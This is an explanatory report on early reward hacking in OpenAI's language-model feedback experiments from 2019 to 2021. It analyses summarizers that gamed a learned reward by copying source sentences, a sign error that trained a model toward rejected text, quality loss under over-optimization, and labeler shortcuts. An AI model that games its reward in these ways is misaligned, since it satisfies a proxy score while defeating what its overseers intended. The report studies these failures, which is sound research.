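# Early reward hacking in OpenAI's language-model feedback experiments, 2019–2021

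## What was OpenAI training, and where could it go wrong?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output instead of a score written by a programmer. People compare several outputs and pick the best, a second network learns to predict their picks, and training pushes the first system towards outputs that the second network scores highly. Between 2019 and 2021 OpenAI, the American company behind the GPT models, published early experiments with this method on language models, which are networks that write by assigning probabilities to the next piece of a text. Much of this worked, but models meant to summarize news articles copied sentences from them, and a sign error in the code trained another model to write the kind of text that labelers had been told to reject. In 2020 the researchers deliberately over-optimized models for a learned score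 and found that the summaries got worse.

Eight OpenAI researchers did the first of this work, partly for safety. They wrote in the post announcing it, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), that they wanted to bring safety techniques closer to the general task of "machines talking to humans". Earlier experiments in learning from human preferences had used Atari games and simulated robots, but several safety proposals of the time needed language. In debate, two models argue a question before a human judge, and in amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from models that handle its parts. The researchers also had a practical reason, which was that reinforcement learning can correct the mistakes a model makes when it writes on its own, while ordinary training on human-written examples does not.

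OpenAI ran three projects a year apart, and Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu and Paul Christiano worked on all of them.

- September 2019: Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 on four tasks. OpenAI announced the results on 19 September.
- September 2020: Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, went back to summarization alone, with larger models and much closer contact with the labelers. They posted the paper on 2 September, and the NeurIPS conference published it the same year.
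- September 2021: Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, extended the method to entire novels, using the larger model GPT-3. It summarized small sections of a book and then summarized the summaries.

### The four tasks of 2019

OpenAI started with a version of GPT-2 that it had trained to predict text from web pages. The model had 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. For two of the tasks, the model had to write in a particular style, and for two it had to write a summary. In the table, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) is the label Reddit users put on a short summary of their own post.

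| Task | Text the model received | Text it had to write | What labelers had to choose | Human choices behind the main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 32 to 64 tokens from a book | 24 more tokens | The most "positive and happy" continuation | 5,000 |
| Vivid description | 32 to 64 tokens from a book | 24 more tokens | The most "vividly descriptive" continuation | 5,000 |
| Reddit TL;DR | A post, cut to 500 tokens | Up to 75 tokens | The best summary, with nothing in it that the post lacks | 60,000 |
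| CNN/Daily Mail | A news article, cut to 500 tokens | Up to 75 tokens | The same, with every quotation verbatim | 60,000 |

Training went well on the style tasks, but problems began with the summaries. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to those of the zero-shot model (the pretrained model with no further training for the task) 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description.

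Researchers usually graded summaries with ROUGE (Lin, 2004), which counts the words and word sequences a summary shares with human-written ones. A program can compute it instantly, so earlier teams had used it as a training reward. Ziegler and colleagues reported ROUGE scores but trained on human choices, because they thought rewards a program can compute were poor proxies for what they wanted. Much of what went wrong concerns whether human choices were a better proxy.

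### How the training worked

The loop began when the researchers sampled four outputs for the same input and sent them to Scale AI, a data-labeling contractor, whose workers picked the best one. Showing four at once let a worker read a long article only once and choose among more options. An earlier version asked labelers to score outputs from 1 to 10, but it did badly because two good labelers would use the scale differently and everyone's scores drifted as the model's outputs changed.

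Next came the reward model. This was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer, which outputs a single number r(x, y) for an input x and an output y. Training adjusts it so that the numbers predict the choices. If a labeler saw outputs y₀ to y₃, the model's probability that the labeler picks output b is

exp r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ exp r(x, yᵢ)

and training raises the logarithm of this probability for the picks that labelers really made. (The 2019 paper prints the expression as a loss, without the minus sign that a loss needs. It looks like a slip of typesetting.) If one output scores 1 and the other three score 0, the formula gives the first a 48% chance of winning, against 25% for a blind guess. Only differences between scores matter here, since adding the same constant to all four changes nothing, so the researchers had to fix the scale themselves. They set the scores to an average of 0 and a variance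 of 1 over the starting model's outputs.

The reward model then replaced the labelers. It was trained on at most 60,000 human choices, and it scored all of the roughly 2 million outputs written by the policy, which is the language model in training. The researchers updated the policy with proximal policy optimization, or PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that samples a batch of outputs, makes several small updates on that batch, and clips the objective so that the policy gains nothing by moving an output's probability far from its value at the start of the batch. The clipping applies to one batch at a time. With 2 million outputs in batches of 512 or 1,024, there were some two to four thousand batches, so the policy could still change a lot over the whole run, and the researchers needed another way to keep its outputs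 close to natural language.

That was the job of a second term in the reward. The quantity the policy maximized was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to output y for input x, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to the same output, and β sets how strongly the term penalizes a difference between the two. Suppose the policy has made a summary twenty times as likely as at the start. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so with β = 0.1, the setting for news articles, the term subtracts 0.3 from the reward. Scoring half a point above the average would outweigh that penalty, but scoring a tenth of a point above it would not. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, in nats, and this report calls the whole term the KL penalty.

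For Reddit posts the researchers used a weaker penalty, β = 0.03. For the style tasks, runs with the same β but different random seeds had ended with quite different divergences, so they let β vary during training to hold the divergence at a target of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for description. Over 24 tokens, 10 nats is about 0.4 nats per token, which means the policy typically made each token it chose about one and a half times as likely as it had been before training.

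According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied and within the range of text where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the style tasks, it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only the style. When the researchers removed the penalty and used an automatic sentiment score as the reward, the policy wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which scored a 99.97% probability of being positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness did not help.

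### What the formula rewards in the end

One can work out exactly which policy this reward favors. Fix an input x. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot raise the average of R, and this holds only if r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) has the same value for every output y. So the penalty on each output grows until it cancels that output's advantage in score. Solving for π gives

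π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The best policy is the starting model with each output's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. When β is very large, this weight is close to 1 for every output, so the policy barely changes. As β shrinks, the outputs with the highest rewards get more of the probability. At β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an output's probability relative to the others by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At β = 0.03, the factor is around 3 × 10¹⁴.

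The formula holds whether or not r is accurate. If the reward model overrates some kind of summary by one point, the optimum multiplies that kind of summary's probability by the same factor of 22,000. Only the starting model's probabilities limit this effect. They keep out gibberish, because ρ gives it almost no probability, but they do much less to keep out bad text that is fluent.

In practice, the trained policies did not reach the optimum. For the sentiment score, where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum by sampling, their policies still fell significantly short after 2 million outputs, the amount of training in the main experiments. More training largely closed the gap.

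For summaries, the researchers used online collection, in which labelers kept judging new outputs while the policy trained, and they retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. Otherwise, the policy could have drifted into kinds of text that no labeler had compared. For the style tasks, labels on the starting model's outputs alone worked just as well. The 2020 project instead collected labels in large batches between training runs. It kept the same reward but changed the starting model. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's post accompanying the paper, explains that training now began from a model that had already learned to imitate human-written Reddit summaries. In the 2020 work, ρ therefore stands for that model. Labelers compared two summaries at a time, and the models had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

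### Reward hacking, and a chain of places to look

Researchers knew before 2019 that such a system might score well and behave badly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) called this reward hacking, in which the objective a designer writes down has an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Its running example is a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes and so shuts its eyes. Several of the causes it lists fit a language model better than a robot. A learned reward may be absurdly high for some outputs, or the implementation may contain a bug. A measure that tracks quality under ordinary conditions may also stop tracking it under strong optimization, which economists know as Goodhart's law. Two of the paper's authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also on the 2019 team, so the team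 almost certainly knew of the danger. The term was still informal, and Skalse and colleagues formally defined it in 2022, according to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026).

In this report reward hacking means getting a high score from a reward in a way that defeats what the reward was meant to measure. That covers a lot of ground, and calling an episode reward hacking does not yet locate the fault. For that it helps to lay the training loop out as a chain:

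what the researchers want → what labelers choose → what the reward model learns → what the code computes → what the policy does

Labelers work quickly from a page of instructions and some examples, and they may reward something the researchers did not intend. The copying in 2019 appears at first to be an example, since labelers did prefer the copied summaries.

The reward model's scores can differ from the labelers' preferences. The model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so its scores are unreliable on text unlike the text in those comparisons. In a 2020 post, OpenAI called the reward model "only a proxy for human preferences", and the decline in quality under heavy optimization that year is an example of this problem.

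The code that computes R can depart from the reward model. It is only a few lines long, but a wrong sign in it will train the policy to pursue something nobody asked for, however careful the labelers were. The term "reward hacking" fits the sign error awkwardly, because the policy did well on a wrong objective rather than exploiting a loophole in a sensible one.

Finally, the policy can fall short of what the code rewards, as the gap from the optimum showed. None of the three episodes comes from this link. If anything, the shortfall offers some protection, because a policy that has not reached the optimum of a faulty reward has not fully exploited the reward's faults.

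In one 2019 experiment, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a classifier, trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive from negative, that always chose the continuation it scored as more positive. This separated the rest of the training process from human error, since the true reward was known and nobody could misread the instructions. With a smaller GPT-2 of 124 million parameters, 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices were enough to train a policy nearly as good as one trained directly on the classifier's score. So the reward model could learn a consistent labeler's preferences well, at least for short continuations and at a modest distance from the starting model (8 nats).

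The classifier's score was still a poor measure of what people like in a story. Labelers preferred a policy trained on 5,000 human choices to one trained on that score in 77% of cases.

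## Why did the 2019 summarizers copy whole sentences?

The style models wrote roughly what their labelers liked after training on 5,000 human choices, but the summarizers, trained on 60,000 choices for each dataset, mostly learned to copy. In the trained models' summaries, 71% of sentences came word for word from the source for Reddit posts, and 98% did for CNN and Daily Mail articles. Ziegler and colleagues, who had not built a copying mechanism into the model, called the results "smart copiers".

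The researchers collected these labels while the policy trained, about three quarters of them in the first half of a run.

The researchers also used supervised learning to train a second GPT-2 on the human-written reference summaries that come with each dataset. For Reddit, these are the users' own TL;DRs, and for news they are the bullet-point highlights that go with an article. The researchers then ran the same 60,000-label reinforcement learning on top of this supervised model. The simplest baseline was lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the text.

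### Counting the copied sentences

To measure copying, the researchers checked whether each summary sentence appeared word for word in the source, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. They counted sentences that did as copied and the rest as new. They also checked shorter runs of words this way.

OpenAI modeled its measure of copying on one from *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017), which tested a summarizer with a "pointer", a built-in mechanism for copying words from the article. That summarizer copied whole sentences 35% of the time, against 1.3% for the reference summaries, and the paper listed this as a main area for improvement. OpenAI's model had no pointer but copied whole sentences almost three times as often.

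In the table, the first number in each cell is for Reddit and the second is for news. OpenAI published the share of sentences that were new, so the copying column is 100% minus that share.

| Model | Sentences copied whole | Accurate summaries, out of 30 | Average ROUGE score | How often labelers preferred it to the model trained by reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 10.6 / 20.6 | 4% / 9% |
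| Supervised | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 11.9 / 31.1 | 3% / 20% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 12.5 / 31.6 | 20% / 26% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | 11.2 / 28.7 | – |
| Lead-3 | all | not checked | 11.8 / 31.6 | 55% / 60% |

Reinforcement learning increased copying on Reddit from 4% to 71% when it started from the zero-shot model, but only from 3% to 6% when it started from the supervised model.

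The measure is strict, so it probably understates how much of the text came from the source. One Reddit post says the musician Emma Blackery's music isn't the most "complicated technical death metal stuff out there". The trained model copied the whole sentence except for the word "complicated", and under this measure the sentence counts as new.

### Which sentences did it copy?

The model did not always copy the opening of a text. Ziegler and colleagues counted how often a summary began with the same three words as its source, then repeated the count on texts that open with filler. On Reddit, these were the 3,762 of 30,000 posts that began with "hi", "hello", "hey", "ok", "okay" or "so". In the news data, they were the 297 of 13,368 articles with a colon in the first three words, such as "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown".

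The trained model copied the first three words of 28.3% of Reddit posts and 77.6% of news articles. For texts that opened with filler, the rates were 0.2% and 1.4%. The post about Emma Blackery opens with "Okay", for example, and the model skipped its first paragraph and started copying at the second.

The zero-shot model also skipped the filler. Its copying rate fell from 1.3% to 0% on Reddit and from 10.4% to 1.0% on news. Reinforcement learning could therefore have made copying more likely across the board without much changing which sentences GPT-2 tended to copy. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues cautioned that they could not show that the reward model had learned anything beyond rewarding copying. On news, the trained model's rate fell 55-fold and the zero-shot model's only tenfold, which might suggest that the reward model had learned more. But the two rates after filler amount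 to only about four articles and three, too few to support that conclusion.

One of the paper's sample articles concerns the Solar Impulse 2, a solar plane that bad weather had stranded in China on its way around the world. The models summarized it as follows:

- **Reinforcement learning only:** the article's first two sentences, unchanged. The weather has grounded the plane, and an overnight stop has stretched to two and a half weeks.
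- **Zero-shot:** one sentence of its own, roughly correct, with the delay rounded down to two weeks.
- **Supervised:** three short sentences on the grounding, the takeoff from Abu Dhabi and the aim of promoting renewable energy.
- **Supervised, then reinforcement learning:** the fullest account, with a mistake in it. According to this summary, the "team" takes turns flying the single-seater. The article mentions a team of more than 60, of whom only the two pilots fly.

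The human-written reference is about half as long as the copied summary and mentions the aim of the flight, which the copy omits. Still, the copy, which is the opening of the article, has no errors and gives the main news.

### How accurate copies could have won

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. The second concerns shortcuts that labelers may have taken. The first does not need any bad labeling at all, and it goes step by step:

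1. The zero-shot model copies now and then. About 4% of its sentences on Reddit and 8% on news come straight from the source.
2. A copied sentence is usually true to the source, while the model's own sentences usually are not. Only 6 of its 30 summaries were accurate on each dataset.
3. The instructions told labelers that a summary is bad if it includes information the text lacks. They did not mention copying. A careful labeler would therefore tend to pick the copy.
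4. The reward model learns from these picks to score copied summaries higher, and the policy produces more of them.
5. Labelers then judge the output of a policy that copies more often, and the cycle repeats.

Some arithmetic suggests the third step was strong. Suppose one of the four summaries on a labeler's screen is an accurate copy, and each of the other three has the zero-shot model's 80% chance of containing something false. All three will be inaccurate about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). In those cases, the copy is the only summary the labeler can choose under the instructions.

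The KL penalty would not have done much to stop the fourth step. At the optimum, a score advantage of Δ multiplies the odds of an output by exp(Δ/β). With β = 0.1, going from 8% to 98% copying takes an advantage of only about 0.6 points, where one point is the standard deviation of the scores on the starting model's outputs. On Reddit, where β was 0.03, going from 4% to 71% takes about 0.12 points. These figures are rough and probably too low, since they treat sentences as if they were entire summaries and assume that the policy reached its optimum. Even so, a fairly mild preference for copies would have been enough to produce a model that mostly copies.

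However, this explanation is hard to reconcile with the supervised model's results. Before reinforcement learning, that model copied 16% of its sentences on news, twice the zero-shot model's rate. If training simply amplified occasional copies, the supervised model should have ended up copying at least as much as the zero-shot model, but it reached only 30%. Its news summaries were already accurate 19 times out of 30, which might have given copying less of an advantage. But that doesn't explain the results on Reddit, where the supervised model was accurate only 8 times out of 30 and started with nearly the same copying rate as the zero-shot model. After reinforcement learning, the supervised model copied 6% of its sentences there, while the zero-shot model copied 71%.

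Ziegler and colleagues did not explain this difference. I guess it comes from the starting probabilities. Human summaries almost never consist of several copied sentences in a row, so a model that has learned to imitate them may give an entirely copied summary a tiny probability, even if it copies a single sentence fairly often. The KL penalty would then heavily penalize copying whole summaries. If that is right, the mechanism in the five steps needs a starting model that is likely to keep copying once it has begun, as the zero-shot GPT-2 was.

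The policy copied less on Reddit than on news, even though the weaker penalty there left it freer to change. News is probably easier to summarize by copying because, as See and colleagues pointed out, articles tend to put the most important information first. The labelers' instructions for news also ruled out any quotation that was not verbatim. A scoring rule may have contributed too. The researchers gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without a line break between its 55th and 75th tokens. The model copied exactly two paragraphs from each of the paper's three sample news articles, which supplies a line break at about the right place.

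The five steps also don't establish whether the reward model learned to recognize accurate summaries or only text that matches the source, which is much easier to detect. Both would lead to the same scores as long as nearly every accurate summary is a copy.

### Was copying a failure?

The copying model, trained by reinforcement learning alone, was far more accurate than the supervised model. The researchers checked summaries of 30 texts from each dataset and counted a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it. The copying model's summaries were accurate for 26 of the Reddit texts and 29 of the news texts, which the paper's prose rounds to 90% and 95%. The supervised model's were accurate for 8 and 19. It paraphrased, but it often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that produced false statements.

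Thirty texts are too few to distinguish 8 from 11 or 19 from 20, so there is no good evidence that reinforcement learning made the supervised model more accurate. The copying model's lead is much too large to be chance. However, the researchers did the judging themselves, and they wrote that they were uneasy about reporting their own labels, which they did nowhere else in the paper.

Copying does not guarantee accuracy, though. In another of the paper's samples, a Reddit user discussing a discrepancy in an election count gives an invented example, introduced by "E.g.", in which a machine shows 120 votes and the election board has a record of 100. Every sentence in the model's summary comes from the post, but the model left out the "E.g.", so the invented numbers read as a report of what happened. The human-written summary makes the user's real point, that nobody knows yet what went wrong.

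Summarization researchers distinguish extractive summaries, made of copied sentences, from abstractive ones, written in new words, and have long known that extractive summaries are safer. *FEQA* (2020) reports that extractive summarizers are largely faithful to their sources because they copy, while abstractive models struggle to be faithful without copying. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues asked whether reported gains in faithfulness came merely from more copying. They compared summarizers with a control that copied to the same degree, and recently proposed methods did not consistently beat it. By that standard, the 26 and 29 out of 30 are much less impressive, since a program that only copies would be expected to score about as well. Ladhak and colleagues also built a system that was both more faithful and more abstractive than their baseline, so a summarizer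 can copy less without becoming less faithful.

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues trained a summarizer with a reward for accuracy alone, given when a classifier judged that the source article supported the summary. They warned that such a reward could lead to summaries that were uninformative or copied heavily from the article, and called this reward hacking. To prevent it, they started from a supervised model and used a KL penalty to keep the policy close to that model.

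On a dataset of one-sentence BBC summaries, the share that the classifier accepted rose from 64% to 95%. The classifier was itself the reward, so the human ratings are better evidence. Raters found 57% of the summaries fully supported by the article, up from 27%. Copying rose only a little. The share of a summary's words that also occur in the article went from 69% to 75%, and the typical copied run stayed at about one word. The summaries got shorter, from about 22 words to 18. So rewarding accuracy need not lead to wholesale copying, at least when training starts from a model that already writes in its own words. This agrees with the 2019 result for the supervised model, although Roit and colleagues gained much more accuracy than the 2019 researchers, who gained almost none.

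Researchers still disagree about whether copying is a fault. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) describes training a model to copy more from the documents it receives, because responses with more copying contained fewer unsupported claims. Trained on only 365 examples, the model beat the best alternative's accuracy by 12.2% to 24.5% on FaithEval, which tests whether a model sticks to the text it is given. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) instead finds that models exploit rewards for faithfulness by copying, and that the usual defenses "only move the hack".

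An exact copy of the right passage may be the best answer for someone who needs to find out what a document claims, and the 2019 model succeeded by that standard. But Ziegler and colleagues wanted a model that could summarize, and the labelers' votes are a harder test of that than accuracy is.

### What the labelers and ROUGE preferred

For each pair of models, three labelers chose the better summary of each of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided. The copying model beat the zero-shot model on 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles, and it beat the supervised model on 97% and 80%. But after 60,000 human choices and 2 million training outputs, it won only 45% and 40% against lead-3, a program that always prints the first three sentences, so the labelers did not reward any skill it had in choosing where to copy from.

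These percentages are less precise than they look. With 1,024 texts, sampling error should move a result by about 3 points. Yet on Reddit, the model with 60,000 labels won on only 40% of posts against the 30,000-label model and on 79% against the 15,000-label model. On news, it beat the 30,000-label model and narrowly lost to the 15,000-label one. Swings this large must have another cause, most likely differences between training runs, and Ziegler and colleagues could not afford to repeat their runs to find out. I would not put much weight on lead-3's exact margin, but it won on both datasets.

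Ziegler and colleagues give conflicting figures for how often labelers preferred the online model to the offline one, for which labelers saw only the starting model's outputs. On Reddit, the figure is 71% in their introduction but 64% in their table of results (and 65% for news). The 64% is safer to use because the paper describes the evaluation behind it. The 71% may come from an earlier evaluation, or it may have been confused with the share of copied sentences, which is also 71% on that dataset. Either way, labelers preferred the online model, and the researchers found that the offline one often wrote inaccurate summaries.

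The supervised model with added reinforcement learning had the highest ROUGE average on Reddit, 12.5, and virtually tied with lead-3 on news, at 31.6. The copying model scored below the plain supervised model on both datasets, although labelers strongly preferred its summaries.

Lead-3 did well on both measures, as it had on ROUGE before. In 2017, the best summarizer from See and colleagues also fell just short of it, scoring 39.5 against 40.3 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words. They explained that news articles put their main points first and that safe choices, such as keeping the original wording, score well on ROUGE. Articles in their data average 39 sentences, so there are many good ways to pick three or four highlights, but a summary gets little credit if its picks differ from those in the single reference. This mismatch could also be why the copying model scored below lead-3,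 since it kept the original wording but did not always take the opening sentences.

On both datasets, ranking the models by how many sentences they copied gives exactly the same order as the labelers' votes. Lead-3 comes first and the copying model second, and even the small differences between the zero-shot and supervised models match. Ranking the models by accuracy gives almost the same order, so the votes between models don't show whether labelers were rewarding accuracy or copying. The reference summaries are a better test because they rarely copy, and labelers strongly preferred the copying model to those as well.

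## Were the labelers at fault, and did better labeling end the copying?

In the 2019 evaluations, labelers preferred the copying model's summary to the human-written reference on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, and they preferred lead-3 to the reference on 97% and 89%. Accuracy doesn't obviously explain this, since people summarizing their own Reddit posts shouldn't need to copy them to be accurate. The researchers did not share the labelers' preference and, according to OpenAI's 2019 post, found the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

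Ziegler and colleagues therefore offered a second explanation, which puts more of the fault on the labelers. Checking four summaries for accuracy requires reading the whole text and comparing every claim with it, while spotting a copy only requires finding the same sentence in the text. A labeler in a hurry could skip the accuracy check and look for copies instead, following the rule that OpenAI put as "if the summary copies, then select it". The reward model would learn this rule as readily as any other, because it learns from the labelers' picks without any information about their reasons.

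Some of the votes fit the idea that labelers only looked for copied sentences. The reference summaries did about as badly as the supervised model's, although that model often wrote false summaries. Against the copying model, the references won on 4% of Reddit posts and 16% of news articles, and the supervised model won on 3% and 20%. Against lead-3, both won on 3% of Reddit posts and 11% of news articles. If the references were accurate and the labelers were checking for accuracy, the references should have done far better than the supervised model. Labelers who only looked for copying would have treated the two alike, since neither copies much.

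The votes do not show whether the labelers were at fault, because labelers who honestly judged the references to be inaccurate would have voted the same way. Ziegler and colleagues gave no figures for how long labelers spent on each comparison. They also did not report a direct test, in which labelers would choose between a poor copied summary and a good one in new words.

### What OpenAI told the labelers

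In its instructions for Reddit posts, OpenAI told labelers to favor summaries that were useful overall, got the main points right and could be understood without the post. A summary was bad if it contained anything the post did not. For news, OpenAI added inexact quotations as a second fault. A copied summary is unlikely to have either fault.

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they had told labelers to penalize redundancy as well, but the printed instructions do not mention it. It may have come up in the roughly 100 example comparisons they also gave Scale, the labeling contractor.

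A careful labeler could also have had good reason to reject a reference. The researchers cut each text to 500 tokens, so longer news articles lost their endings, and labelers apparently read the cut version. The references were highlights written by the news sites' staff, who had the full article. A highlight about the missing ending would have looked like information that wasn't in the article, which OpenAI had told labelers to reject. Ziegler and colleagues did not discuss this possibility. If it happened often, the setup was at fault, because the labelers were following OpenAI's instructions.

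### How often did people agree?

The researchers sent 5% of queries to five different labelers each, to measure how often labelers agreed. After the experiments, two of the paper's authors also answered a sample of 100 of these queries. The table gives the chance that two people picked the same one of the four outputs.

| Who is choosing | Positive sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people guessing blindly | 25% | 25% |
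| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

The margins are 2 points for pairs of labelers and 5 points for the other pairs. Even two authors, who knew what they wanted and had no reason to rush, disagreed on about 40% of queries. That made it hard to tell a careless labeler from a careful one with a different opinion.

These figures come from the paper's appendix. In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues gave 38% for sentiment and 46% for Reddit as the rates at which authors agreed with labelers, but the appendix lists those as the rates at which two labelers agreed with each other. Someone probably copied the wrong row. The appendix is the safer source because it gives all three rates with their margins and explains how the researchers measured them.

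The mix-up matters in deciding whether the labelers were at fault. By the appendix's figures, labelers agreed with one another on Reddit summaries more than they agreed with the authors, as one would expect if the labelers shared a rule that the authors did not. But the gap is only 8 points, with a margin of error of about 5, and on sentiment the labelers agreed with the authors more than with one another.

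The sample also could not show much about copying, because it contained only outputs of the zero-shot model, which copied just 4% of its sentences on Reddit. If a summary has about three sentences, labelers would have had no copied sentence to pick in about 61% of the four-summary queries (0.96¹²).

Scale's quality checks had the same weakness. Scale first had a few trusted labelers answer many queries and kept the ones they agreed on as benchmarks. It then mixed these benchmarks into its freelancers' work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. The benchmarks, too, contained only outputs of the zero-shot model. Freelancers could not tell them from real queries at the start of training, but the difference became visible as the policy changed. By the time the policy was mostly copying, a freelancer could have picked copies on the real queries without looking further and still passed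 the benchmarks, which contained few copies. When a benchmark did include a copy, it would usually have been the right choice.

The need for fast labeling made these problems worse. According to OpenAI, labels typically had to come back about 30 minutes after the model wrote the outputs, and the researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had ended. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's choices. The researchers asked for the same fast turnaround in the offline experiments, so comparing the online and offline models does not show how much harm the speed did.

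### What changed in 2020

In 2020, the researchers blamed the labeling for much of the trouble. OpenAI wrote in a post that year that the earlier labelers "often gave high ratings to summaries we thought were average", and that this affected the quality of the models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how the researchers rebuilt the labeling process.

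OpenAI's researchers replaced online collection with large batches and hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling services Scale and Lionbridge. They paid these labelers by the hour rather than per comparison, which removed a reason to hurry, although labelers still had to reach a minimum speed to pass training.

New labelers were paid for their training, in which they worked through a shared set of comparisons. For some, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later, researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a labeler on a video call. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a common pool, so the researchers could see which labelers differed from the rest, and they dismissed the lowest performers.

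One labeling step made the copying shortcut harder to use. Before labelers could see the post, they had to write down what they took each summary to mean, which the researchers called a "naive interpretation". They then read the post and marked, on a 9-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Stiennon and colleagues found that writing the interpretation first brought out ambiguities that a labeler might miss after reading the post. It also made labelers read each summary as its intended reader would, without the original, and a sentence copied from the middle of a post can easily be confusing on its own.

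The criteria also changed. Labelers now had to consider six qualities, in descending order of weight: whether the summary represents the post well, is clear, is accurate, serves the same purpose as the post, is concise, and matches the post's style. The only faults OpenAI had listed in 2019 concerned accuracy, which now came third. The published excerpt from the new instructions does not discourage copying, and if anything, the point about style slightly favors it.

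Labelers agreed with researchers much more often in 2020 than in 2019. On pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2) in 2020, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4). Chance agreement was 50% in 2020, when there were only two summaries to choose from, but 25% in 2019, so the raw rates aren't directly comparable. A rough correction is to measure how far each rate lies between chance and perfect agreement. By this measure, agreement between researchers and labelers rose from 17% on Reddit summaries in 2019 (a raw rate of 38%) to 54% in 2020. Using the 46% raw rate from the main text of the 2019 paper would raise the 2019 figure only to 28%. Agreement between researchers was almost the same in both years, at 48% and 46% on the corrected measure, so the task had probably not become much easier.

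The 77% comes from the comparisons that the researchers had labeled most. Across the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers agreed with them 73% of the time, ranging from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. Some of the agreement came from teaching. When researchers had discussed comparisons with one another, their own agreement rose to about 95%. The rates therefore show that labelers had learned the researchers' idea of a good summary, which was the purpose of the reforms, but they are not independent evidence that the idea was right.

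### The trained labelers still preferred lead-3 on news

On news, the better-trained labelers of 2020 still preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries, giving them average ratings of 6.23 and 5.54 on a scale from 1 to 7. This suggests that the 2019 labelers' preference for lead-3 did not come from haste.

Length accounts for most of this gap. Lead-3 summaries averaged 475 characters, and the references averaged 314. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that each extra 100 characters was associated with 0.34 more points for lead-3, so at the references' length it would score about 5.68, still a little higher than the references.

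The researchers suspected an error and checked a sample of 143 comparisons. Labelers had rated lead-3 at least 3 points higher than the reference in 20 of them, and had favored the reference by a similar margin in only 7. The researchers read the labelers' explanations for the 20 and concluded that they made sense. The reference left out one of the article's key points in 13 cases and contained information that was not in the article in 10, so at least three references did both.

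The highlights on a news site are not really summaries, because their writers often assume that the reader has already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. One of the paper's samples is a *Daily Mail* article about a Dutch technology firm that hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference describes what the robots are made of and which artist built them, but it mentions neither the firm nor the event. Labelers gave it 3 out of 7, and they gave lead-3, which mentions both, a 7.

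The researchers looked only at the cases that were worst for the references, so the 13 and the 10 do not estimate how often references fail in general. Stiennon and colleagues calculated that leaving out the 20 cases would raise the references' relative score by about 0.5 points, but leaving out the 7 opposite cases too would presumably shrink that effect. Still, for news, the check undermines the 2019 complaint that the labelers' low opinion of the references was a sign of bad labeling. After reading the labelers' reasons, a team with several of the same people decided that the labelers had a point, and warned against treating the highlights as reference summaries at all.

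### On Reddit, copying stopped paying

For Reddit posts, the result was the opposite. Stiennon and colleagues reported that simple copying baselines did poorly there, which was one of their reasons for training on Reddit and not on news. The paper includes three sample posts with ratings for lead-2, the first two sentences of the post:

| Sample post | Lead-2: accuracy | Lead-2: overall | Reference: accuracy | Reference: overall |
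|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missed work schedule | 7 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| An unclear relationship | 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| A boyfriend who plays video games | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

All three copies are accurate but nearly useless. The copy for the third post contains only a greeting and the news that the couple have been happily dating for a year, and it ends before the post mentions video games. For the second post, labelers preferred a reference with a mistake in it to an accurate copy. Three posts are only illustrations, but these labelers were clearly not choosing copies automatically or rewarding accuracy alone.

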